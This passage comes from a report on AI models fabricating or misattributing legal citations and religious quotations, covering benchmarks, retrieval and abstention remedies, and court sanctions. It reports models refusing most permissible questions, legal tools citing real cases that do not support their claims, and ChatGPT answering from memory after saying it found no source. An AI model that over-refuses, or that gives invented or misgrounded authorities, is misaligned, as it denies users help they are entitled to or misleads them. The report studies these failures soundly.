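| 1.23% (best GPT-4o release) | 104 | 19 | 988 | 9.5% |

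The checker is the same in every row, but a larger share of its alarms are false when the drafts contain fewer errors. At the lowest error rate, more than nine in ten alarms flag sound citations. For half of the alarms to be correct at that rate, the checker could flag only about 1% of sound citations.

A flag from such a checker is very weak evidence that a citation was invented, but it is a good reason to open the case, and checking only the flagged citations can save a lot of work. At the 1.23% rate, a lawyer who did this would read 1,092 cases instead of 10,000 and would miss 19 false citations.

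The example mixes two definitions of a false citation. The rates of 6.57% and 1.23% cover only invented cases and mismatched names, while the 84.4% covers all five types of error. GPT-5 found every invented or mismatched citation in the test, but setting r to 100% raises the precision only to 41% and 11%. Counting misrepresented cases as false would increase both b and the precision.

The 10% false-alarm rate may also be too low for GPT-5 as an agent. In LePhantomCite, it raised about 385 false alarms against roughly 1,000 sound citations. The agent could flag a citation, its quotation and its holding separately, so the two counts are not directly comparable. But if 37% of sound citations triggered an alarm, precision at GPT-5.1's error rate would be about 14%.

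### Verses, hadiths and jurists

Religious texts include some of the easiest sources to check and some of the hardest. The Qur'an is one of the easiest because it is compact and has a standard text, so a checker who cannot find a sentence in that one book can conclude that it is not a verse.

The best models can match verses to references without looking them up. Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud (2026), in *Visual Sanad*, showed models images of verses in English translation, each with a correct or incorrect reference. GPT-5.5 accepted none of the 1,800 images with a wrong reference and rejected one of the 600 with a correct one. The images show 100 verses in six designs, so the wrong references make only 300 different pairings. GPT-4o accepted 15% of the wrong references, and seven of the eight open-weight models accepted more than 80%. A warning not to trust decorative borders or "verified" labels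 led some weaker models to reject more of the correct references as well as more of the wrong ones.

Checking what a chatbot writes in Arabic is harder, because the checking program first has to find the quotations. *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in this task. The organisers put 251 questions to six models and asked for evidence from the Qur'an and hadith. Experts in Islamic studies then marked every quotation in the answers. ALLaM quoted 84% of its verses and 59% of its hadiths correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 5% and under 1%.

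Teams then competed to find the quotations, judge whether each was accurate, and correct the inaccurate ones. The table compares the best results with the scores a program would get by giving the same answer every time.

| Task | Best score | Same answer every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the quotations | 90.06 | 36.17 (there are none) |
| Judge whether they are accurate | 89.82% | 70.00% (all are accurate) |
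| Supply the right text | 68.18% | 67.52% (no right text exists) |

(The score for finding quotations is F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100.)

Burhan AI, the team that won the task of finding quotations, used an agent that could write and run code. TCE, which judged accuracy best, retrieved similar passages from the genuine texts and had GPT-4o compare them with the quotation. The comparison was word for word for the Qur'an and more lenient for hadith. HUMAIN won the correction task by trying exact matches first, then the longest shared sequence, then similarity of meaning.

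That correction score is barely better than a system would get by declaring every error beyond repair, and the runner-up scored below that baseline. For about two-thirds of the inaccurate quotations, the experts had found no genuine text that the quotation could be corrected to. Detecting a false quotation is therefore much easier than repairing one. Mubarak and colleagues suggest that developers prevent these errors while the model is writing, for example by having it retrieve authentic sources.

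TCE judged 91% of verses and 87% of hadiths correctly, and the gap was wider for HUMAIN (90% and 77%). The hadith collections are much larger than the Qur'an and their wording varies more, so a quotation that differs from one version may be an error or may match another.

The 2025 competition tested wording more than attribution, because the organisers left verse numbers and narrators out of the quotations that teams had to find. Its 2026 successor, described in IslamicEval's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?*, divides each citation into the verse, the text of the hadith, the isnad (chain of transmitters) and the claimed source. A program can then find that the words of a hadith are genuine but the isnad is not. Magdy (2026), in *Call for Participation*, limited teams to models with at most 13 billion parameters, so the competition does not measure what the largest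 models can do.

A jurist's opinion is harder to check than either kind of scripture. It usually has no single authoritative wording, so an accurate paraphrase may share few words with the source. The jurist may have written it in one of several books, or a student may have reported it. Comparing words also can't show whether a ruling belongs to one school, remains in dispute or depends on the circumstances of the person who asked, distinctions Mouhoub (2026) draws in *Islamic Large Language Models*.

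A simple check against the source could fail with al-Quduri's manual. If a chatbot credited Abu Hanifa with his two students' view that childhood ends by 15, a program that searched the manual would find Abu Hanifa's name and the number 15 close together and might approve the claim.

Even a thorough search may not settle whether an attribution is false. To show that Abu Hanifa never held a view, a checker would need every reliable report of his opinions in searchable form, including those in later books of his school. Failing to find the view in one manual is weak evidence that the attribution is false, much weaker than failing to find an American case in CourtListener is as evidence that the case was fabricated.

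Often an answer gives no name to search for. Akbar and colleagues saw many answers credited only to "scholars". A program that counts only false citations would give such an answer a perfect score because it contains no citations.

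## Can a model be made to hold back instead of inventing?

The two main ways to reduce false attributions while a model is answering are to give it the sources, so it doesn't have to rely on memory, and to get it to decline questions it can't answer correctly. Both prevent some inventions, but neither is reliable. Commercial legal tools that searched real databases still gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of test questions, and the most cautious models often decline questions they could have answered.

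### A true statement with the wrong source

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, sell research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions in spring 2024. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they could not later select the ones the tools had failed.

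Magesh and colleagues checked whether each answer was correct and, if it was, whether the cited source supported it. Suppose someone asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer "yes" is correct and *grounded* if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that recognised the right. It is correct but *misgrounded* if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 decision about police questioning. The researchers counted both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. They classed refusals, and correct answers without citations for the key claims, as incomplete.

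| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | 47–50% |

(The last column follows from the others.)

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without documents. But Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate was low mainly because it gave incomplete answers, or none, to most questions.

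The "hallucination-free" claim is true only in that the links open real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* for every question would also meet that standard. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which a Judge Brinkema wrote the opinion.

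Some of the errors support the earlier conjecture that models lose track of who is speaking in a legal document. Westlaw's tool reported that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised users' intellectual property in the virtual world Second Life. The cited passage describes an announcement by Linden, the defendant. In another answer, it reported that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was.

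Better search would not have fixed these mistakes, because the tool had already found the right case. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers and poor retrieval to 20%. For Lexis+ AI the order was reversed, with 28% and 47%. (One answer can have several causes, and the researchers had to infer them without seeing inside the tools.)

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, including some about overruled cases and points on which courts disagree, so the range of 17% to 33% is not an estimate for everyday legal research.

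### Newer legal tools

The products have also changed since 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study did not cover Lexis' Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, a newer test of a narrower task, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% correctly, and Lexis+ AI's Protégé feature answered 64% correctly. Always answering yes would have scored 50%.

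Westlaw found 91% of the laws in the answer key but gave 596 apparently false yes answers. Lexis gave only 97 apparently false yes answers but found 29% of the laws. One question asked whether a state may deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment payments. For Alaska, Westlaw answered yes and cited real provisions on food-stamp recovery and child support, neither of which grants that power. It made the same kind of mistake for about 20 states.

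The answer key, which government lawyers had compiled, also contained mistakes. Afane and colleagues checked 181 yes answers that conflicted with the key from STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build, and found that 135 were right. Counting those as correct raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. They did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, so those scores are probably a little too low. The difference may be small for Westlaw, since only five of the 47 apparent errors they checked were correct answers. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context.

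Lexis' answers depended on how many states the researchers asked about at once. With three states selected instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. A lawyer who saw only one set of answers would not know that selecting different states could change them.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) is more encouraging. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 research questions without knowing which product had written them. Three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. The specialist tools scored about six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources. But vendors could withdraw before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing. The results are therefore weak evidence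 about Westlaw or Lexis.

A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that both companies' AI tools often cite cases that do not support the stated principle. This is one user's impression, but Magesh and colleagues measured the same error.

### Answering only from approved religious texts

Developers of Islamic chatbots have an additional reason to use retrieval. Mouhoub treats it as a design requirement because the evidence behind a religious answer is part of what makes it legitimate. Fanar, an Arabic AI platform, includes retrieval for Islamic questions. A related system, Fanar-Sadiq, adds standardised citations, a record of its verification steps, and calculators. Other public services include Ansari, Usul and Wisqu. Their error rates are hard to compare because their evaluations are proprietary, according to *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful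 Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026).

Bhatia and colleagues measured the effect of retrieval using a collection of the Qur'an's 6,236 verses and a benchmark of 3,810 questions in Arabic and English. Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered 21.85% of the questions correctly without retrieval. When a search supplied relevant verses, its score rose to 38.85%. It reached 48.90% when it could search repeatedly and read verses before answering. The best system, a larger Fanar model with the same tools, got 57.30%.

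Retrieval therefore helped a great deal, but even the best system failed to answer more than two-fifths of the questions correctly. One likely reason is that the collection didn't contain many of the answers. About 26% of the questions concern inheritance law and 17% other jurisprudence. The Qur'an sets out some inheritance shares but not the opinions of later jurists, so a model still has to supply those from memory.

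A model can also get a basic term wrong. When asked when the time for the dawn prayer begins, Qwen3-4B with retrieval equated dawn with sunrise, when the time for that prayer ends.

The benchmark leaves out questions that have different valid answers in different schools of law, so it can't show whether retrieval stops a model from crediting a Shafi'i ruling to the Hanafi school.

A collection of vetted fatwas would contain more of what jurists actually held. But a mufti writes a fatwa for a particular person's circumstances, and a chatbot could quote a genuine one to someone whose circumstances differ. That would be the religious equivalent of a misgrounded citation. These studies did not measure how often this happens. As a rough comparison, Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by the company's own lawyer-editors and still hallucinated on about one question in six.

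### Telling a model to say "I don't know"

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline to answer when they should. Its benchmark, FiqhQA, has 120 questions on worship, charity, marriage and divorce, drawn from a Kuwaiti encyclopaedia of Islamic law. Each question has an answer for each of the four main Sunni schools, in English and Arabic, which makes 960 answers. For example, the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe a funeral prayer for someone whose body is absent, while the Hanafi and Maliki schools do not. A model that gave the same answer for all four schools would misstate the position of two of them.

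GPT-4o's answers were fully right 46% of the time in English and 28% in Arabic. Most of the difference was in partly right answers, which rose from 38% to 53%, while fully wrong answers rose only from 17% to 19%. In English, GPT-4o did best on the Hanafi school (56%) and worst on the Maliki (37%), perhaps because more Hanafi material is available online.

The researchers then took 48 questions in each language and told three models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. The prompt even threatened the model with jail. In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90% of the questions, got 9% right and got 1% wrong. In English, it declined only 20%, got 45% right and got 40% wrong. (The English figures add up to 105%, so at least one must be slightly off.)

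The questions were the same in both languages, so Gemini's knowledge can't easily explain this difference. Without the warning, Gemini had been fully wrong on 23% of the Arabic questions and 16% of the English ones, a much smaller gap. The instruction seems to have affected how readily Gemini answered more than how well it detected its own errors. In English, a stricter warning even had the opposite of its intended effect on Fanar, whose refusals fell from 25% to 4% when Atif and colleagues introduced it.

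These are old models, but some newer ones also rarely decline to answer when they aren't told to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined only 3.66% of the time on average across the tasks that Elmahjub and colleagues set.

Is a tool that declines nine questions in ten worth having? Suppose a right answer is worth one point and a wrong answer costs c points. Per 100 questions, Gemini's scores would be:

- in Arabic: 9 − c
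- in English: 45 − 40c

Here c is the harm done by a wrong ruling divided by the good done by a right one. The cautious version scores higher than the other version once c is more than about 0.92. When c is 1, the cautious version scores 8 and the other scores 5. When c is 5, they score 4 and −155. A tool that never answers scores 0, and the cautious version beats that only while c is below 9. If c is higher than that, people would be better off without the tool.

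The estimate of 1% is also very uncertain, because Gemini answered only about five of the 48 Arabic questions. A model that was wrong 45% of the time would get five in a row right about 5% of the time. The result is good evidence that Gemini often declined to answer, but not that the answers it gave were reliable.

The value of a refusal also depends on what the user does next. Someone who then asks a scholar is better off than someone who tries other chatbots until one answers.

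### Declining when seven outputs disagree

A developer can avoid relying on a model's own caution by comparing several outputs. Rushdi and colleagues designed a method of this kind for quotations from the Qur'an and hadith:

1. Collect seven outputs for each quotation. Some came from published results, and the researchers produced others with models from different families.
2. Measure how many outputs differ from the majority. If five agree, the disagreement is two in seven.
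3. Choose a threshold, using quotations with known answers, and decline whenever the disagreement is above it.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the error rate among the answers that remain, to make sure the threshold is strict enough.

The bound matters because a threshold can look good by luck. If three of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could be higher. The *Clopper-Pearson* bound here is 7.6%, the highest true rate that would still produce three or fewer errors at least 5% of the time.

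Trying several thresholds and keeping the best one creates more chances for luck. A *union bound* corrects for this by dividing the 5% among them. With five thresholds, each gets 1%, and the upper bound rises to 9.7%. (These numbers are illustrative.)

Rushdi and colleagues tested the method on development data from the third part of the competition run by Mubarak and colleagues, in which systems had to correct misquotations. When the method declined 44% of the quotations, it was right on 94% of the rest. Out of 100 quotations, it would therefore leave 44 to a person and get about three wrong. It passed the best competition score after declining only 14%, though that score came from different data.

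The 94% may be less impressive than it sounds, because for about two-thirds of the misquotations in the competition, the right answer was that no genuine text matched. If the seven outputs mostly agreed in those cases, the method could score well without correcting many quotations.

The method also cannot detect an error that all seven outputs share. If seven models were each wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, all seven would be wrong about once in ten million quotations. But if they had all learned the same misquotation from the web, they would all repeat it, the disagreement would be zero, and the system would accept the misquotation at any threshold.

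The statistical bound does not solve this problem. It counts any shared errors in the data used to set the threshold, but it can't identify new ones. It is also no longer valid if users ask about texts where shared errors are more common, which might include little-known hadith.

### When the right ruling is missing

Different models do make the same errors in law. Demir gave ten models a passage that cited a bankruptcy case, *In re Bernal*, and a list of possible holdings that did not include the right one. All six text-generating models chose the same wrong holding instead of "none of these".

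That was one of the CaseHOLD items from which Demir had removed the correct holding. The other four models were *decision models*, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The results for some of the ten, and for a small model called Qwen3-8B that Demir trained himself, were:

| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Declined when one was right |
| --- | --- | --- |
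| Jev (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra (decision model) | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 21.8% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on Jev's probabilities | 31.2% | 24.6% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B made the fewest wrong choices in the table, but only because it declined most of the time, even when a right answer was available. As with Gemini on the Arabic questions, a low error rate is hard to interpret without the number of needless refusals.

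Jev was the most cautious of the ten original models, but it wasn't clearly better at recognising a missing holding. Gemini identified 62% of the missing holdings while needlessly declining 4.2% of the other items. None of the decision models matched that at the same refusal rate. Their main advantages are that they are cheap and that a user can adjust the probability at which they decline.

Demir also combined the two kinds of model, accepting Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider chose the same option. This reduced wrong citations from 18.4% of all items to 9.4%, while the share of correct outcomes stayed at about 78%. However, the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was among the options rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Avoiding 9.0 wrong citations thus required 9.7 extra reviews, which is worthwhile if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a needless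 review. For a court filing, it is probably much worse.

This check misses a wrong citation only when both models choose the same wrong holding. Since 9.4% is about half of 18.4%, pplx-decider made exactly the same mistake as Gemini in about half of the cases Gemini got wrong. If the two models' errors had been independent, they would have matched much less often.

Demir's test covers only one way for an authority to be missing. In practice, a later court may have overruled the case, or the case may come from the wrong jurisdiction. The multiple-choice format also makes declining easier than in ordinary drafting, because "none of these" is one of the options.

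### What each remedy misses

| Remedy | Errors that still get through |
| --- | --- |
| Searching a legal database | A real case that says something else, or a party's words credited to the court |
| Using only vetted religious texts | A genuine text that does not fit the question, or an answer from memory when the texts have gaps |
| Telling the model to decline | Errors the model is confident about |
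| Comparing seven outputs | Errors that most or all of the outputs share |
| Requiring a second model to agree | Errors that both models make |

Retrieval can make a model less likely to refuse, which complicates the obvious next step of combining the two. A search will usually find something that resembles the question, even if no document answers it. When asked about Judge Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI should have said that no such judge existed, but it found a real case and built an answer around it.

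A failed search also does not guarantee a refusal. In the test by Vals AI, ChatGPT sometimes said that it could not find a judgment or law but answered from memory anyway. Some of those answers earned partial credit, which is another example of grading that rewards a guess.

A better rule would be for the model to decline unless the source supports the claim in the situation at hand. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for a standard of this kind, under which the cited authority must be real and must fit the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. Applying that rule requires the kind of reading that the Westlaw tool got wrong in *Bragg*.

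Adding more models would help only if they made different mistakes. If a developer gave seven models the same misleading passage, they might all misread it in the same way, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the attribution was right. Letting each model search separately might reduce this problem, but none of these studies tested that.

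## What harm have false citations done in the courts?

Most of the harm that courts have recorded is wasted time and money, through fines, repeated work, rejected briefs and delayed trials. Some litigants have also lost motions or whole claims because of false citations. A ruling that rested on invented law and stood because nobody noticed would be worse, but there would be no record of the mistake. The nearest documented examples are from 2025, when two American federal judges issued rulings that contained false quotations or invented statutory text. They withdrew the rulings after lawyers questioned them.

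### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It had 206 entries on 10 July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 979 around the end of January 2026. A later version of his page lists 1,352. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, reported 2,184 entries as of 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. The total grew more than tenfold in 15 months, but the rate of additions rose only from nearly four a day in the second half of 2025 to nearly five a day in 2026.

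Charlotin's database includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out bare accusations, except for a few that he chooses to list as alleged. Many entries record only a warning, and most of the American ones involve people without lawyers, so the database is not a list of sanctioned lawyers.

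The total understates how many filings contain false citations, because the database omits fakes that nobody notices and those that a judge disregards without comment. Charlotin told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more". A few disputes appear twice, including one in Maryland whose two entries spell a party's name differently, but these duplicates are unlikely to offset the missing cases.

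The sample is also biased towards errors that are easy to catch. Of the 50 newest entries on the January page, 47 involve at least one invented authority. The other three involve only false quotations, misdescribed cases or overturned law. A brief that only misdescribes real cases may well go unnoticed, so the database probably undercounts misattribution especially.

Vaquill counts 885 American entries (59%) that involve people representing themselves and 587 that involve lawyers. A year earlier, the self-represented share was 58% in the data Pfefferkorn analysed in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The number of entries grew about fivefold over that year, so entries involving lawyers grew about as fast as the rest.

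Pfefferkorn examined 114 cases involving American lawyers. Half of the 129 firms and offices were solo practices, and another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers. The false citations came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and the defendant's in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT. Small firms may have less help with checking, but the study doesn't include their share of all court filings, so it cannot show that their lawyers are more likely than others to file false citations.

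The most detailed count outside the United States is from Canada. In *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) found 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions published between January 2024 and 10 March 2026. Seven of the decisions date from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. Self-represented litigants submitted the fake cases in 78% of the 111 decisions. In 82 decisions, the court found or presumed that AI was responsible.

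The Canadian figure is also a minimum, because 54 of the decisions mention fictitious cases without identifying them. If those 54 decisions involved as many fictitious cases on average as the other 57, the total would be roughly 300 to 400.

The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 confirmed or suspected cases in Britain by late October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). The Bureau's count also covers other problems, such as AI-generated witness statements. One of the 25 was a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, in which a barrister relied on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge.

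### The first famous case

*Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in a federal court in New York, made the problem widely known. Two lawyers filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. Rule 11 requires legal arguments to rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it, and Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

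Castel found that the lawyers had continued to defend the cases after the other side reported that the cases did not exist, a finding the Delaware Court of Chancery later quoted. He punished them for this as well as for trusting ChatGPT. He concluded that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they had made false and misleading statements to him.

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled hoping in 2023 that the publicity would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the mistake, a hope he now calls naive. Vaquill's counts of American entries involving lawyers are 4 for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to early October.

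### Fakes on both sides

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides cited cases that do not exist. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the Mississippi city over legal fees. In November 2025, the city asked Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi to decide the case without a trial, and Withers filed a brief opposing this. Aycock could not find some of the authorities each side cited. Her *Order to Show Cause* (2025) required the four lawyers to appear before her with two copies of each of six cases, four cited by the city and two by Withers. The lawyers then admitted that the citations came from AI tools and that they had not verified them.

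One of the city's fake cases was *Buckner v. Walker*, supposedly a 2022 decision of the same court. Its docket number includes the letters SA, as does the number of *Withers*. These are apparently the initials of Judge Aycock, who was hearing *Withers*, so the city in effect attributed the fake ruling to her.

Judge Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi raised the matter of fake citations on her own initiative, although opponents usually have a strong reason to expose each other's mistakes. Her *Sanctions Order* of June 2026 describes how the fakes got past four lawyers. Aycock found that the city's lead lawyer had used research software that the lawyer knew was not designed for Mississippi law. Her firm's policy required her to check the software's output. Withers's lead lawyer had used a drafting program and said she did not know what a hallucinated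 case was, but Aycock did not believe her. The two local lawyers had allowed their signatures to be put on the briefs without reviewing them.

Aycock could not decide the city's motion because of the false citations. She halted the case and cancelled the trial, which was due to start on 23 March 2026. In June, she removed all four lawyers, barred the two lead lawyers from appearing in the district for two years, and imposed fines totalling $8,000. She gave Withers and the city 60 days to find new lawyers, and said she would dismiss Withers's case if he had neither found a lawyer nor chosen to represent himself by 7 August.

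Aycock acknowledged that this could cause hardship for the clients, but wrote that the hardship "must yield to the seriousness of the misconduct here". The fines went to the court, so they did not compensate either client for the lost trial date.

Two months after apologising to Aycock, Withers's lead lawyer repeated the mistake, filing papers in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that contained invented cases and statutes.

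### A correction that left the law wrong

In the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, the lawyer who removed the quotation marks from false quotations but kept the false propositions was his firm's AI specialist. He chaired its AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of the search tool he had used to help draft the brief, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. He assigned the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself.

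One error left in the corrected brief was its use of *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, a real decision from 2002. The brief cited it for the idea that fiduciaries, people with a duty to act in another's interests, almost always have personal financial interests aligned with those of the organisations they serve. Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery found no such idea in the decision, which concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit.

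The lawyer complained that the defendants should have discussed the problem with him before telling the court. Will answered that there is "nothing to negotiate or compromise" when a lawyer submits false citations.

Will ruled for the lawyer's clients anyway on 2 February 2026, after the defendants had exposed the errors, so the false propositions probably did not affect the result. But the defendants had to check two versions of the brief, and the court spent another nine months on the matter. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that on 13 November, Will ordered the lawyer to pay the court $2,500 from his own pocket.

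A similar attempt at correction had much worse consequences in Oregon. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the corrected papers omitted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had been cited to support, which the court called a coverup. According to Charlotin, the court struck the briefs and dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the client cannot bring them again. Vaquill puts total penalties and legal costs at about $110,000, the largest amount in the database for a case involving an American lawyer.

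### Who bears the cost

Losses on the scale of *Couvrette* are unusual among the cases that courts catch. The 50 newest entries on Charlotin's January page had these outcomes:

| Outcome | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| A warning and nothing more | 16 |
| No sanction recorded | 13 |
| Arguments or filings struck or ignored | 4 |
| An order to pay a penalty or costs | 4 |
| Claim dismissed, or dismissal recommended | 2 |
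| Other, such as an order to explain, a referral to the bar or compulsory training | 11 |

Courts were more lenient with people who represented themselves. Fourteen of these 30 litigants received only a warning, compared with two of the 18 lawyers.

Sanctions aimed at a lawyer can also harm clients. In *Mavy*, the Arizona disability-benefits case, a judge reversed the original sanctions but then reinstated two of them on other grounds, one removing the lawyer from the case and the other striking the client's brief. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months. Any other clients they had before that court would presumably have needed another lawyer during that time.

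The clearest documented loss to a self-represented litigant is in *An v. Archblock*, the Delaware case in which the petitioner attributed an invented sentence to *Deutsch*. He had asked Will, the judge who later handled *Leiske*, to make the other side hand over evidence. She denied the motion because of his false citations, as she explained in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI*.

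In December 2025, a California appeals court ordered another self-represented litigant to pay $64,235, which included a fine and legal costs. Charlotin's entry doesn't show how much of this was due to the false citations.

It is often hard to tell whether false citations caused a defeat. In *Moore v. City of Del City*, the Tenth Circuit upheld the judgment against a self-represented litigant and gave the misuse of AI as an alternative reason for dismissing the appeal. The litigant would have lost even without the fake citations. People with weak arguments may also be more likely to file invented cases, because a chatbot has fewer real ones to find. Counting every defeat in the database as harm done by AI would therefore exaggerate the damage.

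The cost to opponents is easier to measure when a court orders repayment. Sawicki (2026) reports in *Calif. Atty Wins $25K Fee Sanction Over AI Errors* that a federal court in California awarded a lawyer $25,000 for answering an error-ridden motion and for the dispute that followed. In another case, listed by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a judge ordered two firms to pay $11,747.95 each towards the other side's fees and costs. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay opposing counsel up to $10,000, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

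These awards are much larger than is typical. Only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record any payment above $1, and the median of those payments is $3,000. Cases with large awards are more likely to make the news, so they are a poor guide to the average cost. Opponents still have to check the citations even when they receive nothing.

The opponent may also be the weaker party. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawyers accused the former head of Alabama's prison system of citing fabricated authorities in two motions. Three of the official's lawyers confirmed that an AI application had invented them, according to the *Sanctions Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. A prisoner without a lawyer or a legal database would have had much more trouble detecting the fabrications.

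Nobody seems to have measured how much of judges' time false citations take up, but individual cases give some idea. Will searched beyond Delaware for the *Deutsch* sentence. Aycock held a hearing and wrote a 23-page order about six citations, and her court had sanctioned lawyers for similar conduct in two other cases the previous December. Other litigants presumably waited longer as a result, though none of these decisions measures the delay.

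### When the judge's own ruling is wrong

In all of these cases, someone caught the false authority before a judge relied on it, but in a shareholder lawsuit against the company CorMedix, the errors reached the judge's own opinion. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss the shareholders' claims. His opinion misreported the outcomes of earlier cases and quoted words that do not appear in them, according to The Washington Times (2025). He withdrew it after lawyers pointed out the errors, according to *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). Senator Chuck Grassley, who investigated, dates the defence lawyers' letter pointing out the errors to 22 July.

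Neals later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his office's policy (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). He also wrote that withdrawing the ruling promptly had avoided "any irreparable harm to litigants or counsel". That may be true, but for about three weeks the shareholders had a favourable ruling that relied partly on invented quotations.

Judge Henry Wingate made a similar mistake in Mississippi that July, when he issued a restraining order against a state law that limits the teaching of diversity, equity and inclusion in schools. His opinion attributed invented text to the law and named people who were not parties to the case. The invented text was more central to the decision than a bad citation on a side issue would have been, because a judge needs to know what is in a law before blocking it.

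Both judges admitted that their staff had used AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Bloomberg Government's *Judges Admit to AI Use After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025) reports that they rescinded and replaced the rulings. The two cases are strong evidence that invented text can get into a court order and take effect, but weaker evidence that it changed the result, because each judge might have ruled the same way with accurate sources.

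According to Charlotin, a judge cited four invented cases in a matter before the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India. He also lists a Scottish employment tribunal's judgment in *Peggie v. Fife Health Board*, which contained two false quotations. The tribunal corrected the judgment but denied that AI was responsible, and Charlotin marks the use of AI as alleged.

False authorities from prosecutors are worrying because someone's liberty may be at stake. A senior British prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). In *Kjoller v. California*, a court ordered a prosecutor to explain a filing that included an invented case. Neither account describes a conviction that depended on an invented case, so for now that harm is feared but undocumented.

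### Invented cases in legal databases

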